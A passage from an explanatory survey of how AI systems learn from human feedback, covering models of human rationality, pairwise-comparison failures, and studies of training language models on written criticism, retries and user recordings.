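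However, choices alone cannot reveal $\beta$. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that they identify only $\beta$ multiplied by the scale of the rewards. Someone who chooses carefully between slightly different options can produce the same data as someone who chooses carelessly between very different ones. A claim about how rational people are is therefore meaningful only if the reward scale is fixed.

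Changing $\beta$ also cannot correct for a bad habit, because the exponential rule treats mistakes as random and a person with a bad habit makes the same mistake every time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes a model that allows for such habits and adapts to a person over a short episode. The model predicted people's behaviour better than the exponential rule did, even though the reward was known. A rule that cannot explain people's behaviour when their goal is known will struggle to infer the goal from that behaviour. Some of the misfit may instead come from the quantity inside the exponent, since Knox and colleagues kept the same rule and found that regret predicted people's preferences better than summed reward did.

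Near-duplicate options cause a different problem. Suppose a person can walk round either side of a lake and likes both equally, but the robot's map lists two almost identical routes on the left and one on the right. The exponential rule predicts that she will go left two thirds of the time. If she picks a side first, she goes left only half the time, and the robot wrongly infers that the route on the right is better. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* recommends grouping similar options in such cases.

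Comparisons of two options avoid this problem, but the Bradley–Terry model also predicts that the odds for different pairs multiply. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested the axiom behind this prediction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and found that it fails for similar chatbots. Uneven sampling of newly launched chatbots did not seem to be the cause. The older theory that the paper describes as closest to its own account holds that people compare two things only on the features that distinguish them, which a single score for each chatbot cannot capture.

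Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let $\beta$ vary from one answer to the next. A language model estimates the probability, $D$, that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice, and the program then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\tau - D)}}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ changes around it. With $k = 10$ and $\tau = 0.5$, an answer with a 90% chance of bias gets a $\beta$ of about 0.02, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.98. The estimate depends on the answer the annotator chose, so someone who avoids a common trap still counts fully.

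Language models trained this way chose biased answers less often, even when biased labels outnumbered correct ones by three to one. But Horter and colleagues simulated the labels, using questions that have a best answer, such as probability problems. Judging whether someone's preference for a gentler reply is a bias would be much harder. The method can only reduce the weight of a suspect answer, so an undetected bias still distorts the reward model.

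Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that no single rule will be enough, and that models of people need to adapt to the person and the context, and change over time. Such models would require much more data about each trainer, and Milli and Dragan's results suggest that a more detailed model could still make inference worse.

A learner may also lack the right explanation for a person's feedback. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that feedback can concern a single action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and that a learner should distinguish between them. It should also recognise when it cannot represent what the person is trying to teach. If the dog's trainer were praising it for walking slowly, a learner that considered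 only "stay on the path" and "reach the house" would grow more confident of "stay on the path" every time she praised a step along it.

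## Written criticism as feedback to language models

A trainer can praise her dog for walking slowly, but the dog may not work out that she is praising its pace. If the learner understands language, she can tell it to walk slowly. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied how a program could infer a trainer's preferences from whatever she chose to type.

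### What different sentences reveal

They first studied how people teach other people. In an online game, a learner steered a robot for eight seconds per round, collecting coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see what the shapes were worth. After each round, the teacher sent the learner chat messages. Each of the 104 pairs played ten rounds.

Teachers wrote evaluations of what the learner had done ("Good job"), instructions about what it should have done ("Top left would have been better") and descriptions of what mattered ("I think Yellow is bad"). Evaluations appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. Teachers mostly gave descriptions at first, then switched to evaluations as the learner improved.

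The researchers' program turns each message into a number for its sentiment, $\zeta$, and a list of the features it refers to, $\mathbf{f}$. It then looks for the values, $w$, that best explain the sentiment:

$$\zeta = \mathbf{f} \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

Suppose the robot has collected a yellow circle and a pink square, and the program starts with an estimate of 0 for each. "Not a good move", with a sentiment of −10, refers to both objects, so both estimates fall to about −9.6. "Yellow circles are bad", with the same sentiment, lowers the estimate for the yellow circle to −9.8 and leaves the one for the pink square at 0. The program still learns from a number, as TAMER does, but the words determine which objects the number applies to. Sophie's trainers had no reliable way to specify what their feedback referred to when they clicked on a bowl.

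A "pragmatic" version adds two assumptions about how people talk. If a teacher just types "pink circles", she probably means they are good, and if she doesn't mention a feature, it is probably not worth pursuing. Another 148 people then taught the programs live. The pragmatic version earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% for the literal version and 44.3% for the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. Both versions relied on lists of colour and shape words made for this game. A neural network trained on the earlier conversations scored 35.0% without such lists, but it misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

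### Instructions for now, descriptions for later

Whether a person should instruct or describe depends on how long the learner will be on its own, according to Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*. Imagine a guide advising a tourist who is picking mushrooms. "Take the spotted red one" is ideal advice for the patch in front of them, but a description of which colours are bad also helps in patches they have not reached. If the tourist will make $H$ choices, the value of a piece of advice is

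$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{later}}$$

At $H = 1$ only the present patch matters, while at $H = 4$ later patches make up three quarters of the value.

In an experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists by choosing instructions or descriptions from menus. Nearly all used both, favouring instructions for tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions for the rest. A learner can use this pattern to decide how widely to apply the advice. A learner that inferred both the speaker's preferences and how far ahead the speaker was thinking earned an average of 0.94 per choice in later patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took the speaker's words literally. Learners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. This partly addresses Milli and Dragan's warning about misjudging the teacher, since the learner can stay uncertain about what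 kind of teacher it has.

Participants also regularly chose a true description even when an exaggeration would have earned more. In theory, a speaker who cares only about the tourist's choices should exaggerate whenever it helps, for example by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. The participants' honesty fits the communication view better than the idea that people use words purely to steer behaviour.

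### Three uses for one comment

A language model can take a whole comment as input, without anyone listing the words the comment might contain. For example, if the model summarises a post in which a woman asks whether to lend her brother money, a reader can write, "You left out that he still owes her for the car."

The simplest way to use a written comment is to add it to the conversation and ask for a new summary. The model then has the reader's exact words, and she can check whether the new summary follows them. But the model's parameters don't change, so it may leave out the same kind of fact for the next reader. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes how some systems save written reflections on past failures and show them to the model on later attempts.

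Developers can also train the model to produce the revised summary directly from the post. The improvement then lasts beyond the conversation, but the training example no longer includes the comment, so it doesn't show that the debt was the reason for the revision. If the revision misapplied the comment, the model learns the mistake.

A program can also turn a written comment into a score, perhaps 2 out of 5, and train the model to score higher. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method, but the user writes a description of the desired behaviour once, before training. A language model compares the learner's behaviour with the description and outputs a reward, so the learner can practise without a person present. In three tasks, this served users' aims better than reward functions learned from labelled examples. In both methods, however, the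 learner receives only a number, so a 2 for leaving out a fact is the same training signal as a 2 for bad grammar.

### From a hundred comments to five thousand

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to train on revisions, using only 100 comments that the researchers wrote on a model's summaries of Reddit posts. The model produced 20 revisions of each summary, a program picked the one most similar in text to the comment, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on the chosen revisions. In 51% of comparisons, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to ones Reddit users had written. The figure was 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. The test used only 100 posts, so each figure had a standard error of 5 percentage points.

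At the time, only the largest models could use comments. When the researchers asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 got 38.5% of the sentences exactly right, and none of the smaller ones reached 9%.

In a larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to name the most important flaw in each of 5,000 summaries. Picking the revision most similar to the comment no longer worked better than picking at random. The researchers suspected this was because their own earlier comments had often described what the summary should contain, while the annotators' comments were more varied. They therefore asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the comment, and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". This method still uses a score, but only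 to choose between revisions.

Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to human ones 31.3% of the time. For a model trained on the human summaries, the figure was 28.9%, a small difference given the margins of error. The human summaries were much better than the Reddit users' own, which partly explains why 31.3% is so far below the earlier 51%. When the researchers added a reward model trained on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries, the figure rose to 50.8%. The reward model alone did better than the comments alone, and combining them did better than either.

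As a control, the study had the model revise its summaries without seeing any comment. Evaluators preferred these revisions to the originals 59.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for revisions made with the comment, so much of the improvement came from making a second attempt. The comments did help the model fix the main flaw the annotator had named, which it did in 49.6% of revisions with the comment and 30.8% without it. Choosing the best of several revisions raised the rate with comments to only 57.4%.

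### Using feedback or just trying again

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test with the same kind of control. A student model attempted each problem up to ten times, and a teacher model commented on each wrong answer without giving away the solution. Thirteen open models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, played both roles. The table shows the percentage of problems students solved within ten attempts minus the percentage they solved on the first, in percentage points.

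| Task | Retrying without comments | Student's own comments | Best teacher's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced about half of the gain that students made with the best teacher. Even a student without comments gets some feedback, because the program asks for another attempt only after a wrong answer. The table shows what written comments add to this information. It probably overstates what an ordinary teacher adds, since the last column uses the best available teacher for each student.

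Cupiał and colleagues then compared all 169 pairings of student and teacher. Depending on the task, the student's identity explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, and the teacher's only 1% to 12%. They concluded that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck. But these gains include those from retrying, so part of the student's share may reflect how much a model benefits from extra attempts, regardless of the feedback. For a given student, the choice of teacher could still matter considerably.

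There is better evidence that using feedback is a separate skill from solving problems. GPT-OSS-120B solved more problems than Gemma4-31B on the first attempt in three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually gained much more from the comments and finished ahead. Teaching seems to be a separate skill too. In 29% to 41% of comparable pairs of teachers, the one that was worse at solving the problems got better results from its students. All the teachers were language models and all the problems had answers a program could check, so the study doesn't show how well models use a person's criticism of work that a program can't check, such as a condolence letter.

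### Comments as guidance, rewards as judge

A model that follows comments well in conversation may still learn little from them. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that rewarding a model for every correct answer in an exchange that includes comments does not require it to learn from the comments, because the objective would remain well defined even if they were meaningless. In their experiments, this training improved the answers that models gave after a comment but barely improved their first answers, although most users want a good answer the first time.

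Their first remedy, self-distillation, trains the model to give its revised answer to the original question. If $x_0$ is the question, $y_1$ the revised answer, $R$ the reward and $\bar R_0$ the average reward of the first attempts, the model's parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(x_0,y_1) - \bar R_0)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)\,\big]$$

The update has the same form as COACH's, with a calculated advantage in place of the trainer's number. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets two of eight first attempts right, then all eight right after reading comments. A common method subtracts the average score of the revised answers from each revised answer's score, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns nothing from its success. Subtracting the average score of the first attempts instead gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In theory, the update should also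 correct for how likely the model was to give the revised answer without the comment, but this correction made training unstable, and the method worked better without it.

The second remedy trains the model to predict the comment, which preserves more of what the critic wrote. A model that can predict a critic's objections can also criticise its own drafts when no critic is available. Both methods beat the alternatives on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

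These results support the communication view up to a point. The comment contains information that the reward lacks, and the model has to interpret it to benefit. But in self-distillation the reward still determines which revisions the model learns from. If a critic asks for something the reward doesn't measure, a revision that follows the advice may score no higher than the first attempts, in which case training doesn't favour it. The yellow square in Sophie's kitchen similarly influenced what Sophie tried, while rewards determined what it learned.

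*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues for removing scores entirely. It traces their use to the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximising a sum of numerical rewards. The hypothesis dates from a time when algorithms could use only numerical feedback. Judge models often write their reasons before giving a score, but training usually discards the reasons. The paper compares learning from verbal feedback to image generation. Image generators can combine captions from their training data into a picture of something new, such as a banana surfing, and a language model trained on answers with mixed reviews might similarly produce an answer that deserves only praise.

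Criticism can be wrong even when its wording is preserved. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that critiques written by language models may be biased, and that training can reinforce the bias. Much of the recent research uses such critiques because they are cheap, so the "trainer" is often another model with its own errors about what people want.

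### What users wrote and what they did

*Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automated criticism of websites. Two models, Inkling and Qwen, built 200 websites, and 24 people tried to complete tasks on them while a browser extension recorded their screens. The participants then wrote comments. Another model, Gemini, listed the problems it found in the recordings. Automated agents produced two more sets of criticism, one by using the websites and the other by reading only their code.

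A coding agent repaired the sites in response to each set. A program then traced every changed line back to the step in which the original model had written it, and rewrote that step. Each model trained on the corrected record, which read as if the model had built the better site from the start. The table shows the share of 184 tasks that a test agent could complete on new websites after this training.

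| Source of criticism | Number of criticisms | Inkling | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| Reading the code | 2,979 | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Agent using the site | 544 | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Comments people wrote | 341 | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Recordings of people | 585 | 84.8% | 90.8% |

Criticism of the code worked best, or tied for best, for repairing existing sites but worst for training. Comments that help a model fix one piece of work are therefore not necessarily useful for training it.

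Six people also compared the new websites in pairs without knowing which model had built them. The models trained on recordings had the highest Elo ratings, 1,023 for Inkling and 1,014 for Qwen, against 997 and 1,007 for the originals. The models trained on criticism of the code came last, at 974 and 982. But the 95% confidence intervals overlapped, and Li and colleagues do not treat the order as settled. The trained Inkling's 26-point lead over the original would mean winning only about 54% of comparisons. The sources of criticism also differed in how many problems they reported, which may explain some of the differences in ratings.

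If the advantage of recordings is real, what people did was more useful for training than what they wrote. A recording can show someone failing to find a filter, which she may forget to mention afterwards. But she isn't trying to tell the model anything while she searches. Her behaviour is evidence about what she needs, as in Jeon and colleagues' scheme, and Gemini could have misread it.

### Why users explain so little

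Few people write criticism outside experiments. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 users to find out why, and sorted the answers using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation, under which speakers should be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative.

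They identified four barriers, each involving both the system and the user. When a chatbot loses track of the goal, people start a new chat instead of correcting it. When it invents facts, checking whether it has followed a correction takes so much work that people skim the answer and move on. Many know that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot seldom asks. People also often give too little detail for it to act on, for instance by just repeating the request. Some of the five inexperienced users hadn't known they could correct it.

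Sharma and colleagues then built an interface that lets users attach comments to particular passages, compare versions and answer questions that help them clarify their criticism. Twenty people completed one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT. With the interface, 58% of feedback messages referred to the user's goal, compared with 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% said specifically what to change, compared with 66%. Messages were also more than twice as long, but they were not significantly clearer, and participants rated the finished texts about the same. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

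The interviews also suggest that silence is hard to interpret even when users are free to say anything. Several people said they accept a flawed answer and fix it themselves because this is faster than explaining the problem. In the logs, such a conversation can look the same as one that ends with a satisfied user, so a system that treated silence as approval would learn to repeat the flaw.
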